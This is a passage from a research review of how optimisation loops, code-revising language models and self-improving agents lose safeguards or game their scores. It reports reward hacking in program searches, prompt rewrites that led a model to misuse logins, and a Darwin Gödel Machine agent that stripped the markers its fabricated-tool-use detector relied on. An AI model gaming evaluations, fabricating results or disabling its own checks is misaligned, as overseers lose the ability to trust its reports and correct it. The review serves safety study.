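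So and colleagues recorded the simulator's predictions before running these loops, and all the paired results in the table fell within its 95 per cent ranges. Their record across the whole project was more mixed. Of the 177 predictions they registered in advance, 113 were right, 49 were wrong, 9 were partly right and 6 were impossible to judge. They worked out the drift explanation only after an earlier prediction of selection in AppWorld had failed to replicate.

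### What harm audits catch

The gates described so far count only task success. Another group of gates also rejects deletions that cause harm, which helps block deletions that expose the harness immediately. The strictest version of the batch audit checks for new harm on every trap task in the batch. It found new harm in 14 of the 18 deletions that removed the last effective protection, but in only 2 of the 29 masked deletions.

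Giving harm more weight in the score has the same limit. The team recalculated the AppWorld decisions by subtracting 20 times the increase in harm from the gain in success. Acceptance of exposing deletions fell from 42 to 17 per cent, but acceptance of masked deletions fell only from 57 to 56 per cent because there was hardly any harm to penalise.

Small audits can also miss harm that no other safeguard masks. In a version of OpsSim without redundancy, each of four kinds of trap had exactly one safeguard against it, so every deletion caused some harm. The researchers predicted that the batch audit would keep all six harnesses protected, but it failed to protect five. Each deletion affected only one kind of trap, and a batch with about four trap tasks often contained none of that kind. Raising the share of trap tasks from 10 to 50 per cent reduced the failures to one in six.

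A larger audit of 120 harm runs solved this problem by rejecting all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted. In AppWorld, where the safeguards overlap, the same audit kept all six loops protected, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only one. More trap tasks can therefore correct an omission, but they do not detect the loss of a second line of defence.

### The same harness with a weaker model

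A lower margin does no harm until something else fails or changes. To test one such change, So and colleagues ran the finished harnesses with other models, as an operator might after a provider's update or when moving to a cheaper model.

In one loop with the full batch audit, the gate accepted three deletions without finding new harm, which left only the matching rule. On new trap tasks, DeepSeek misused a login in 2.5 per cent of runs under this reduced harness and in none under the starting harness. Qwen3-30B did so in 57.5 per cent of runs under the same reduced harness, although it had caused no harm under the full set of safeguards.

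How often Qwen3-30B misused logins depended on which safeguards remained. Under harnesses with the owner label and at least one other safeguard, it misused them in 2 of 200 runs. With the label alone it did so in 9 of 40 runs, and without the label in 89 of 200. The model solves only about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, and it ran out of steps in most runs under every harness. Because it struggled under all of them, the differences in misuse are evidence that it was not just trying things at random. The two models rely on different safeguards, so a rule that was redundant for DeepSeek could be essential for Qwen3-30B.

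Few operators, however, would switch to a model that fails 95 per cent of the work. With Luna and Sol, which can do the tasks, the harnesses that had lost depth caused only about 2.5 percentage points more harm than those from the paired gate. The large increase shows what can happen when margin is lost, but it does not estimate the effect of a typical model change.

Capable models can also make a written safeguard redundant by behaving well without it. In a simulated shop, the researchers deleted the instruction to ask customers before changing their orders or accounts, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. No test with that model could have shown that the instruction mattered. It would matter with a model that did not ask by default, so the harm from losing it depends on which model is used in future, which the benchmark does not measure.

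### Edits that a language model wrote

In the 18 loops without planted deletions, protection was lost less abruptly. A language model asked to make the harness cheaper seldom deleted a whole safeguard, but usually rewrote the check inside it. One rewrite changed the account check so that it applied only when the agent was unsure who owned the login. An agent that wrongly believes a login is the requester's will therefore skip the check, although this is the case it was meant to catch. When it was the only safeguard in the harness, the rewritten check allowed misuse in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for the original.

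The gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 16.3), so the optimiser did gain from weakening safeguards. The instruction to reduce cost probably contributed to this weakening, since a model-based judge found a weakened safeguard in 12 of 50 proposals written under that instruction and in none of 40 proposals that could only add tips.

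The team divided the AppWorld harness into the heading above the notes, the template for each note, the login rules and a section for tips. GEPA edited these parts for task success alone, with no instruction about cost or efficiency. It kept each candidate that beat its parent on four tasks, then returned the one with the best result on 27 validation tasks. Improvements of up to 22 points on the validation tasks did not carry over to new tasks. The final harnesses solved 35 to 45 per cent of the new tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the starting harness.

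All three final harnesses contained the login rules word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. One was the starting harness. In the other two, GEPA had changed the note template from a statement of whose login it was into an instruction to use the stored details. One version ended with "Use these exact credentials to authenticate to {app} as {owner} whenever needed". With Qwen3-30B, the two rewritten harnesses led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting harness.

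Comparing the safety sections before and after would have shown no change. The new instruction conflicted with the login rules, and DeepSeek followed the rules while Qwen3-30B sometimes followed the instruction. The judge that looked for weakened safeguards also missed this instruction. It flagged 17 of GEPA's rewrites of the rules, but 13 of those had made a rule stricter and only two had relaxed one, neither of which GEPA kept. This is a case study of three runs and seven harmful episodes, and the researchers did not test which part of the rewritten text caused the misuse.

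### Gates that kept the margin

The table compares six AppWorld loops for each gate, all with planted deletions. The last two columns give the average results of the final harnesses on new tasks.

| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Average margin (2 at the start) | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Trap-free tasks solved with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Split-half | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 37% | 40% |
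| Full batch audit | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Audit with 120 harm runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Margin-aware | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The paired gate kept the most margin, but only because these safeguards had almost no downside. The margin-aware gate is designed for the harder case, where safeguards have a larger downside. It accepts a candidate only if harm stays within the limit no matter which single safeguard is removed. Its average margin is below two mainly because 30 trap tasks per test give a noisy estimate, and the gate let through 4 of the 22 deletions it should have stopped.

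In OpsSim with three steps, where safeguards used much of a very tight step budget, four of six paired greedy loops ended unprotected, and no margin-aware loop did. The margin-aware harnesses kept three safeguards each and solved 65 per cent of trap-free tasks, while the greedy ones solved all of them. Keeping a spare safeguard therefore lowered the solve rate on these tasks by 35 percentage points.

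The read-only gate is simpler. Before each test, it restores the safety text to the wording in the current harness, so edits to that text never take effect. In OpsSim, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected, with success at 95 per cent. The loops still deleted the demanding safeguards around the frozen rule, which left them without defence in depth. Freezing a single rule also requires knowing which rule matters most, and this may differ for the next model.

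When a model wrote the edits, the loops that froze all the safety text solved 73 per cent of new trap-free tasks, the highest rate for any gate. The starting harness solved 40 per cent. There were only four such loops, but they suggest that most of the available improvement lay outside the safeguards. Freezing did not prevent every loss of protection. One final harness gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". The margin-aware gate also missed a loss. It tested whether safeguards were present and effective in combination, but it allowed the matching rule to become weaker in all three loops with free rewriting.

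### What real protections cost

All these loops ran in two environments with one kind of harm each, and safeguards hindered the agents unusually strongly because they had only three steps. Whether a significance test would protect a working agent's safeguards depends on how much they hinder it in practice. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures from switching built-in security mechanisms on and off in six harnesses for coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same language model, GLM-5.2.

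The 23 tasks contained attacks, such as a document that presents deleting a database table as a necessary step. Separate programs checked how much of the legitimate work the agent had done and whether the attack had worked. The table gives the share of checks passed across all harnesses that allowed both settings.

| Mechanism | Work done, off | Work done, on | Attack effects, off | Attack effects, on |
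|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 70% | 36% | 8% | 1% |
| Network isolation | 91% | 66% | 57% | 1% |
| Project trust settings | 100% | 80% | 75% | 40% |
| Approval before actions | 95% | 77% | 96% | 29% |
| Filter for injected instructions (one harness) | 85% | 83% | 27% | 23% |
| List of allowed commands | 99% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Limits on file locations | 82% | 82% | 95% | 47% |
| Permissions for external tools | 73% | 74% | 82% | 54% |
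| List of forbidden commands | 95% | 100% | 42% | 1% |

The protections' effect on legitimate work ranged from a 34-point loss to a gain. Losses were high where the work needed the same capability as the attack. Under network isolation, 161 of the 162 lost checks required network access, while checks on local code hardly changed. In read-only mode, 347 of the 367 lost checks required a lasting change to files. Such losses partly reflect a poor match between the setting and the task, since nobody would choose read-only mode for an agent that has to write code.

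The same mechanism can also lower scores much more in one harness than in another. Requiring approval lowered the score by 45 points in Qwen Code and 32 in GitHub Copilot, but made almost no difference in Claude Code or Codex CLI. The project trust settings lowered the score in only one of the five harnesses, Gemini CLI, which would not start in a project marked as untrusted.

The formula for *z* gives a rough idea of whether an optimiser would delete these protections. If σ is 0.5, as in the worked example, a paired gate with 40 tasks is more likely than not to accept a deletion that gains at least 13 points. Deleting approval, network isolation or read-only mode would gain more than that on average. Deleting the list of allowed commands would gain only 1.5 points, and a paired gate would need about 3,000 tasks to be more likely than not to accept it. A paired gate would therefore normally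 keep the list, but a greedy gate could lose it by drift. This is only an illustration, because Zhu and colleagues counted checks within tasks and did not run an optimiser.

The list of forbidden commands improved the work, but about half of that improvement came from blocking attacks that would have put a secret signing key in the report. Those attacks also spoiled the report, so blocking them raised the score. In a benchmark without attacks, that part of the improvement would disappear, and an optimiser would have less reason to keep the list.

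An optimiser could often disable one of these protections by changing a setting, without deleting any code. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 implementations of the protections across 40 harnesses, and all but 32 had a setting to switch them off. The figures for how much legitimate work the protections blocked all come from one base model. Another language model stood in for the person who approves or refuses each action, so a more careful reviewer might have blocked less of that work.

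### Guardrails against failures that never happened

A harness can grow when its optimiser is scored differently. *Phantom Guardrails* tests optimisers that aim to make observed failures disappear. In its small board game, a language model reads the records of twelve games and chooses from four guards. One guard blocks violations of a "special rule", which in the program means illegal castling. The game cannot normally produce that move, so the guard has nothing to stop unless the researchers insert one by hand.

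Five language models acted as proposers, with 60 runs for each set of games. They chose the guard in all 60 runs when the games contained a real violation, and in none when the games were legal and had no noticeable pattern. When the games were legal but some moves happened to repeat a square, they chose it in 15 runs, usually claiming that repeating a square broke a rule. No such rule existed, and every move in the records was tagged as legal.

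The 15 cases depended on the wording of the task as well as the pattern. They disappeared when the instructions no longer said that the games were failures, and also when an added sentence stated that the tags covered every rule. Patterns that resemble no familiar board-game rule, such as moves in the same column, produced no false guard in 180 runs. One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate of 25 per cent is weak evidence about proposers in general.

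The study then put the proposers in a loop that accepted any addition that did not lower the score. The useless guard was in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and 11 after the fourth. A stricter loop, which required the score to rise, still let the guard into two harnesses because it arrived in the same edit as useful guards. The researchers had ruled out removal in both loops, so the guard stayed in any harness it entered.

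Requiring evidence solved the problem in this setting. The proposer had to name a game in which the guard would have prevented a failure, and a program checked the claim. All 60 harnesses acquired the two guards they needed, and none acquired the useless one. The check was possible because the game's rules were completely known, which is rarely true of the harms that operators worry about.

Removing either the useless guard or a masked safeguard leaves the observed failures almost unchanged. In another test environment, *Phantom Guardrails* gave proposers a list of how much each guard had contributed and let them remove guards. They removed 94 per cent of the guards that contributed nothing. When the list wrongly showed that a useful guard contributed nothing, they removed it 96 per cent of the time.

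A redundant safeguard could correctly receive a zero on such a list because another safeguard had already blocked every failure. Pruning by contribution would then remove it along with the useless guards. Requiring a past failure as evidence could also prevent anyone from adding a second safeguard against a harm that the first already stops.

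## Program search and repeated code revision by language models

Because So and colleagues proposed most of the deletions in their loops themselves, their experiments show what a gate accepts but reveal less about what a language model does when free to rewrite a program. Other researchers have had models revise the same code many times, or have put a model inside a search that keeps whichever program runs fastest or uses the least compute.

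Some programs in these experiments did the scored work properly but lost a protection. Others are cases of specification gaming, because the operator would reject their scores after learning how the programs achieved them.

### Ten rounds of revision with no gate

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that handled security-sensitive work, such as validating login tokens or building database queries. Expert reviewers and static analysis tools, which look for known flaws without running the program, had found no vulnerabilities in them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to revise each program and then to keep revising its own output, for ten rounds in total.

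The researchers ran four such chains for each program, using a different kind of request in each chain. They checked the resulting 400 revised programs with static analysis and manual review.

| Request to the model | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Make the code faster or leaner | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |
| Make the code "better" | 67 | 14 |

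The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds of revision, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Even when the request was to improve security, only 27 per cent of rounds left the program more secure.

Some of the vulnerabilities came from removing a protection. When asked to speed up a memory allocation function, the model deleted the function's bounds checks in the first round. It was asked only to improve a database function, and by the second round it had removed parameterisation, which keeps user input separate from the database command so that an attacker cannot insert commands.

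Many other vulnerabilities were flaws in code the model had added. Almost a third of those in the feature chains, for example, were concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. The total of 387 therefore includes more than lost protections.

This experiment did not score or filter revisions. Each revision became the starting point for the next, so the results show what the model tends to propose. Among these results, the lost bounds checks most closely resemble omitted protections. The prompts for faster code included an instruction to preserve functionality, but a bounds check has no visible effect on valid input, and nothing in the loop tested invalid input.

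The method supports the modest claim that GPT-4o tended to make these ten programs less secure when nobody intervened. Shukla and colleagues tested no other model and no chains in which a person reviewed the changes. They also found that a 10 per cent rise in code complexity was associated with 14.3 per cent more vulnerabilities, but their regression treats the 400 programs as independent even though the model made each one from the one before.

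The abstract gives a 37.6 per cent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives no starting count for it, and the original programs were supposed to have no vulnerabilities.

### What a clean scan can miss

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with gates. They used 24 programming tasks in Python and Java, each with its own tests, and again made four kinds of request over ten rounds, which gave 96 chains for each model. With GPT-4o, 43.7 per cent of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to the static analysis tool Semgrep.

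That figure counts findings of every severity. The researchers then tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, counting only high and critical findings. Between 4.2 and 10.5 per cent of chains got worse, depending on the model. The average number of serious findings per program rose by 0.13 with one model and fell slightly with the other two. The scans are therefore weak evidence that revision makes serious vulnerabilities more common.

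Semgrep finds only patterns for which it has rules, and a missing check often matches none of them. In one chain, the user asked the model to simplify database query code, and the model deleted the function `validate_user_input`. Semgrep reported nothing new because the queries were still parameterised. For injected commands, this was a masked deletion, because the parameterisation still blocked them. In another chain, when asked for an administrator shortcut, the model added a way around the permission checks.

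Chen and colleagues looked for such losses by having another model, Claude Opus 4.5, count latent security problems in the code before and after revision. These problems included missing defensive logic and badly handled errors. The table gives the results for GPT-5-Nano with different gates.

| Gate | Chains with more serious Semgrep findings | Chains with more latent security problems | Lines added or deleted |
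|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The gap between the two methods is clearest in the Semgrep row. No chain gained serious findings, but the reviewing model found more latent security problems in about a fifth of them. These are omitted protections, because someone could write a rule that checks whether a validation function is still in the source code.

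The paper reports a wider gap in its comparison of three models, where the reviewing model found deterioration in 42.5 to 52.5 per cent of chains. These figures count reliability problems, such as unfinished methods and resource leaks, not security problems.

With the Semgrep gate, the share of chains with latent losses rose from 12.5 per cent (12 of 96) to 20.8 per cent (20 of 96). Chen and colleagues conclude that the gate made these losses more common, but their figures give this little support. A difference of that size would occur by chance more than one time in ten if the chains were independent, and the paper reports no significance tests. Adding tests to the Semgrep gate brought the share back to 12.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the model may take a clean scan as evidence of safety and attempt larger changes, but it changed about as many lines with the Semgrep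 gate as with no gate.

The evidence for the full system is stronger, because a fall from 12 chains to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The system searches the code for security-critical parts, such as functions with names beginning `validate_` or lines that refuse permission, and records them as "anchors". Its gate rejects a revision that fails a test, adds serious findings, changes too many lines or removes an important anchor. In the paper's tests, the system completed 77 per cent of the requested changes.

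The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the system. The anchors protect the same kinds of defensive code that the reviewer checks for, and a gate that rejects more changes gives the model fewer chances to do damage. The reviewing model can also be wrong, and the researchers manually confirmed only the three examples they describe in detail.

### Searches that removed a constraint

A program search looks for programs that score higher. The older repair tools that passed their tests by deleting features mostly removed or rearranged existing statements, but a language model can write a new program. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three search tools that use language models on ten problems in computer systems. An evaluator scored each program, usually by simulation.

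One problem, called Prism, was to place AI models on graphics processors as cheaply as possible. Each processor has limited memory, and the program stored that limit in a variable. When the search tool OpenEvolve let the language model rewrite the whole file, the language model deleted the variable. The missing variable caused an error, but the new program caught it and carried on, so the limit no longer applied.

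Another problem, Cloudcast, was to send data to several cloud regions at the lowest cost. The model was meant to improve only the function that chose the routes. When it was allowed to rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that failed to send some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90 per cent. In the final comparison of valid programs, none of the search tools beat the published human design on average.

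Cheng and colleagues call both cases reward hacking, and this report counts both as gamed. A placement that does not fit in memory cannot run, and a broadcast that leaves out data has failed, so the operator would reject the savings. Neither evaluator checked the requirement independently of the program, which is the kind of gap that leads optimisers to omit protections.

The memory limit shows how similar the two classes can be. If the limit had included a reserve for unexpected demand, a program that ignored the reserve might have run well in the simulator and saved real money. Its score would then have been genuine, and the reserve would have been an omitted protection.

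A third search had to balance work among the "experts" of a language model, components that each process part of the input. It achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. This is also gaming, because the score measured how evenly the load was spread and the program had discarded most of the load. The researchers fixed the problem by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

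Cheng and colleagues found that such failures were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files. They recommend starting with small edits to a marked part of the program and keeping constraints such as the memory limit outside it. This protects these constraints only if the search tool enforces the markers.

### An editable region that nobody enforced

Poudel, Wu and colleagues found in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) that OpenEvolve version 0.5.1 did not enforce them. They were looking for better eviction policies. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and an eviction policy saves memory on long prompts by choosing which results to discard. The search scored policies on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks.

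In two early runs, the best policies scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88 per cent of the stored tokens. This was so close to the 95.7 scored without any discarding that the researchers became suspicious. They inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept all of them.

This happened because the language model had dropped the expression `[-k:]`. The original code sorted the tokens so that the most important *k* came last, then used this expression to select them. Without it, the function returned the whole list. The evaluator never checked the list's length, so keeping every token gave an excellent score. With the expression restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The project's best policy, which the researchers developed largely by changing the starting program and the available features themselves, scored 84.6.

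The researchers then marked off an editable block for the scoring formula, which excluded the selection function. In a run of 1,500 rounds, the search had found a promising policy by round 1,073 that scored 90.7 on the main evaluation. By round 1,264 it had discarded that policy for another program that scored 95.6. In that program, the language model had rewritten the selection function and again dropped the expression that limits the list.

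Poudel and colleagues trace this to two gaps in OpenEvolve. Its standard prompt had no instruction that part of the file was off limits, and the function that applies the model's edits did not reject changes outside the markers, so the markers were only a convention. In the same run, a model's edit reduced a protected data structure from 22 fields to five. The researchers estimate that enforcing the markers would take about ten lines of code, and also propose adding a sentence to the prompt.

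Both episodes count as gaming the benchmark, because a policy that discards nothing saves no memory. The model was allowed to edit the selection function in the early runs, but not in the later one. Enforcing the boundary markers would therefore have prevented only the later episode. Checking the length of the returned list would have prevented both, and the researchers now treat any policy that fails this check as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

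Dropping an expression is an ordinary programming mistake, and the search kept the change because it raised the score, so the model need not have intended to cheat. The evidence about the editable region comes from one completed run; two similar runs stalled. It therefore does not show how often other OpenEvolve users would have this problem.

### Cache programs with good scores and broken rules

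A program can also break the rules of the system around it. *VULCAN*, a 2027 conference paper by Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, describes searches for better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast store that must remove old items to make room for new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rules for the libCacheSim simulator, and the score depended on how often the cache already held a requested item.

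Each program had to report to the simulator how much memory it used for records about each item. Several programs, including the best one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to decide whether the cache was full, so these programs could store more items than the memory limit should have allowed. This is gaming, because the extra hits came from memory the programs were not supposed to have.

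The researchers then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that could search the simulator's code and run its own tests. Its programs did not under-report memory, but several of them, including the best one, overwrote a value they were only allowed to read. The second-best program contained a double free, which means releasing the same piece of memory twice. This can crash a program or create a security hole.

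The tests never triggered the double free, which was in the simulator's function for removing a particular item by its identifier. The evaluator called only the function that chooses an item to remove. Memory safety was therefore an omitted protection, and one test of the untested function could have exposed the loss. The rule against overwriting the value was probably an omitted protection too, since the evaluator did not check it and the paper does not attribute any of the score to breaking it.

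The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for how much these programs improved on a simple baseline, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but both describe the same kinds of defect. The more capable agent avoided the false memory report but still broke other rules.

Dwivedula and colleagues first restricted the model to choosing among eight items that an existing rule had already selected. The resulting programs had no safety errors but hardly improved on that rule. Their final system, Vulcan, gives the model more freedom over the decision while keeping memory management in code written by developers. The model writes in a restricted language without pointers, memory allocation or unlimited loops, so it cannot write a double free. This protects memory safety without adding anything to the score, but it does not cover properties that the language's designers left out.

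### Stored answers and fresh inputs

Caching is a plainer example of specification gaming. If a benchmark times a program on the same inputs every time, the program can store the answers and look them up, which may appear thousands of times faster than computing them. On new inputs, the program has to do the calculation and most of the apparent gain disappears, so an operator who wanted a faster calculation would not accept the first measurement.

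*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop agents from passing with memorised answers. It contains 722 small programs for agents to speed up. A separate judge generates fresh inputs from secret seeds, using one seed for practice scores and another for the final grade. The program must give correct results on every graded input.

The judge also counts a change in speed only if it is statistically significant. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four earlier benchmarks in which only 6.11 per cent of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard versions when timed over 30 runs. Noise can therefore make a search accept useless changes to code, as it did with changes to agents' harnesses.

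Testing on new inputs exposes gaming that depends on knowing the inputs. It would not have exposed the eviction policies that kept every token, because those policies also scored 95.6 on the full benchmark. It would reveal the double free only if a new input caused the simulator to remove an item by its identifier.

### A better average and a worse forest

The clearest outweighed case comes from an ecosystem model. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 to improve the part of the model that predicts how much land burns. The agent could use information such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, but it could not use latitude and longitude or write special rules for named regions.

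The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions where little land burns. Lowering the predictions under certain conditions can correct this, but it can also lower them in boreal forests, the northern forests where large fires occur. The agent produced two versions of this correction, one stronger than the other.

| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
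| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

An optimiser that selected by global score would have chosen the stronger version for a gain of 0.0007, which Srinivasan and Paragiri consider too small to distinguish from noise. The stronger version lowered the scores of two boreal regions by about 0.10 and 0.07, and the gentler one by about 0.006 and 0.003.

The global score is an average that includes the boreal regions, but improvements elsewhere offset the damage there. If the boreal regions made up a twentieth of the average, for example, a fall of 0.086 there would lower the global score by only about 0.004.

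Adding only 0.01 times the boreal score to the global score would put the gentler version ahead, because its 0.082 advantage in the boreal score would count for 0.00082. A gate could also set a minimum score for each region.

In this run, a separate process used another instance of GPT-5.5 to judge the regional results instead of relying on the global score. The judge rejected the stronger version, and the run accepted the gentler one. The agent's original instructions had asked for regional checks, but in a run with only those instructions, the agent still proposed a change that damaged the boreal regions.

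Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean example, from a single run that their system certified as complete. They saw similar patterns in other runs, not all of them certified, but did not measure how often an average selects the worse version or how often the judge changes the outcome. The boreal score is also a measure of accuracy, not a safeguard such as a permission check. The example shows that an average can favour a damaging change, but not how often a search would remove a safeguard to raise the average score.

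## Audits of recorded self-improvement runs

Several developers of self-improving systems have published the changes their systems made during a run. Researchers can search these records for damaging changes that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit the published runs of five systems for what they call harness tampering. A change counts as tampering if it makes a new version look better without improving it, or if it breaks an integrity condition such as staying within authorised access. The term therefore covers both corrupted scores and lost protections.

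### Where an edit fails and what it breaks

Wang and colleagues give each finding two labels. The first is its functional role, meaning the part of the loop in which the failure occurs:

- execution configures and runs a version
- evaluation turns the version's outputs into scores or judgements
- selection decides which versions to keep
- recording stores versions, results and decisions
- propagation passes versions, memory or context to later rounds.

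The second label is the obligation that the edit breaks.

| Obligation | Condition that must hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that it is there to support |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event, value or decision it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the procedure that governs it |
| Authorisation and access | An action and the resources it reaches stay within the permitted boundary |
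| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required identity, contents or validity |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right producer, version, run and source |
| Required-set completeness | Every required member is present when a judgement or handover takes place |

Overwriting a measured accuracy with 1.0, for example, is a failure of recording and of representational fidelity.

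### How well the auditors found planted edits

Nobody had labelled the real edits as tampering or harmless, so Wang and colleagues planted edits whose status they knew. They took recorded changes from AFlow, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert between one and five pairs of edits into each. In each pair, one edit broke a chosen obligation, while the other was in the same place and had the same apparent purpose but broke nothing. This pairing meant that an auditor could not do well just by recognising GPT-5.6's style. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt included real examples of tampering that the researchers had found by hand.

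The auditors then did two tasks. In the first, they judged whether particular lines were tampering, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4 per cent of the time. The second task was harder because the auditors had to find the tampering themselves among all the other edits. The table shows some of the results for this task.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless twins flagged | Obligation named correctly | Cost |
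|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 61.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | 55.2% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 46.0% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | 16.4% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | 59.2% | $4 |

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs because it was cheap for its accuracy. The obligations column counts every missed edit as wrong. Counting only the edits it found, Luna identified the right obligation for about three in five and the right functional role for just over half.

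### How often Luna flagged a change

The audited systems differ in what they can edit. In ADAS, a fixed language model writes new agent designs as code, while AFlow searches for better arrangements of model calls, called workflows. HyperAgents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. The agents in ScientistOne, an automated research system, edit the workspace and shared settings for their tasks, but the system does not evolve its own harness. Wang and colleagues included it as a borderline case.

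| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

These are rates of Luna's findings, and Luna makes mistakes in both directions. A common way to correct for a test's errors is to subtract the false-positive rate from the observed rate, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. For ADAS this gives

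(0.846 − 0.063) / (0.749 − 0.063) = 1.14

or tampering in 114 per cent of iterations, which is impossible. The correction fails because Wang and colleagues measured the error rates for single planted edits, whereas an iteration can contain many edits, each of which gives the auditor another chance to raise an alarm.

If Luna wrongly flags each harmless edit 6.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three harmless edits per iteration would produce a finding in 17.7 per cent of iterations, which is close to the whole rate for AFlow. About 20 harmless edits per iteration would produce the HyperAgents rate. Real changes often contain many edits across several files, so false alarms could account for much of the difference between systems. However, the harmless twins resembled tampering, and ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering,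 so the true rates could be higher than the reported ones.

Having people check Luna's findings would be more conclusive than these calculations. Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, but they report the results only in supplementary material and do not adjust their main figures for them.

They also traced the ancestors of each system's best agent. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The information released for ADAS was not enough to reconstruct its ancestry. AFlow and ScientistOne accumulated few findings, but their runs lasted at most 20 iterations, so findings had less time to build up. Persistence does not help confirm a finding, because a harmless edit that Luna wrongly flagged would persist in the same way. If a finding is real, however, its persistence means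 that selection by score did not remove the damage.

### Corrupted scores and ignored obligations

Two findings that breach the same obligation can affect the score differently. Suppose an edit leaves failed runs out of a results file, which breaches the completeness obligation. If the program calculates accuracy from that file, the score will be too high. If it has already calculated accuracy, the score is still correct, but anyone who later reviews the run lacks a complete record. In the second case, the complete record is an omitted protection, because a test could count the entries but the score does not depend on them.

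Separating these cases would require undoing each flagged edit and scoring the version again. The main results include no such test, and by design the labels do not depend on whether an edit helped the version. So none of the rates above measures corrupted scores alone or lost protections alone.

In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of findings were in evaluation, where an edit is most likely to affect the score, and half of all findings concerned procedural integrity. In AFlow, 48 per cent concerned provenance, which can fail while every score is correct. Execution was the most common role in ADAS, with 42 per cent of findings. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a more even spread, with 30 per cent in recording. These shares are only a rough indication, and modest differences between them mean little, because Luna often chose the wrong label on planted edits.

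### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, monitored its code changes and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This is compatible with Luna's findings, because an edit can be tampering without being malicious or harmful. In a separate experiment, however, Zhang's team found a clear case of an agent disabling the check on its own behaviour.

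The experiment was an attempt to stop fabricated tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history of commands and results to work from, it sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

Each agent's score was its average over three programming tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log with no fabricated tool use. A clean log could earn up to one more point if the model used tools in all its calls. The harness added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log would copy these markers into its own text, so the detector searched the model's text for them.

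In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 scored 1.67 through real improvements, including better logging of tool calls and attempts to remove fabricated calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. The modification that produced it replaced the marked log entries for each tool's name, input, result and follow-up response with structured entries that held the same information but had no markers. The model could still fabricate tool calls, but the detector could not find them without the markers.

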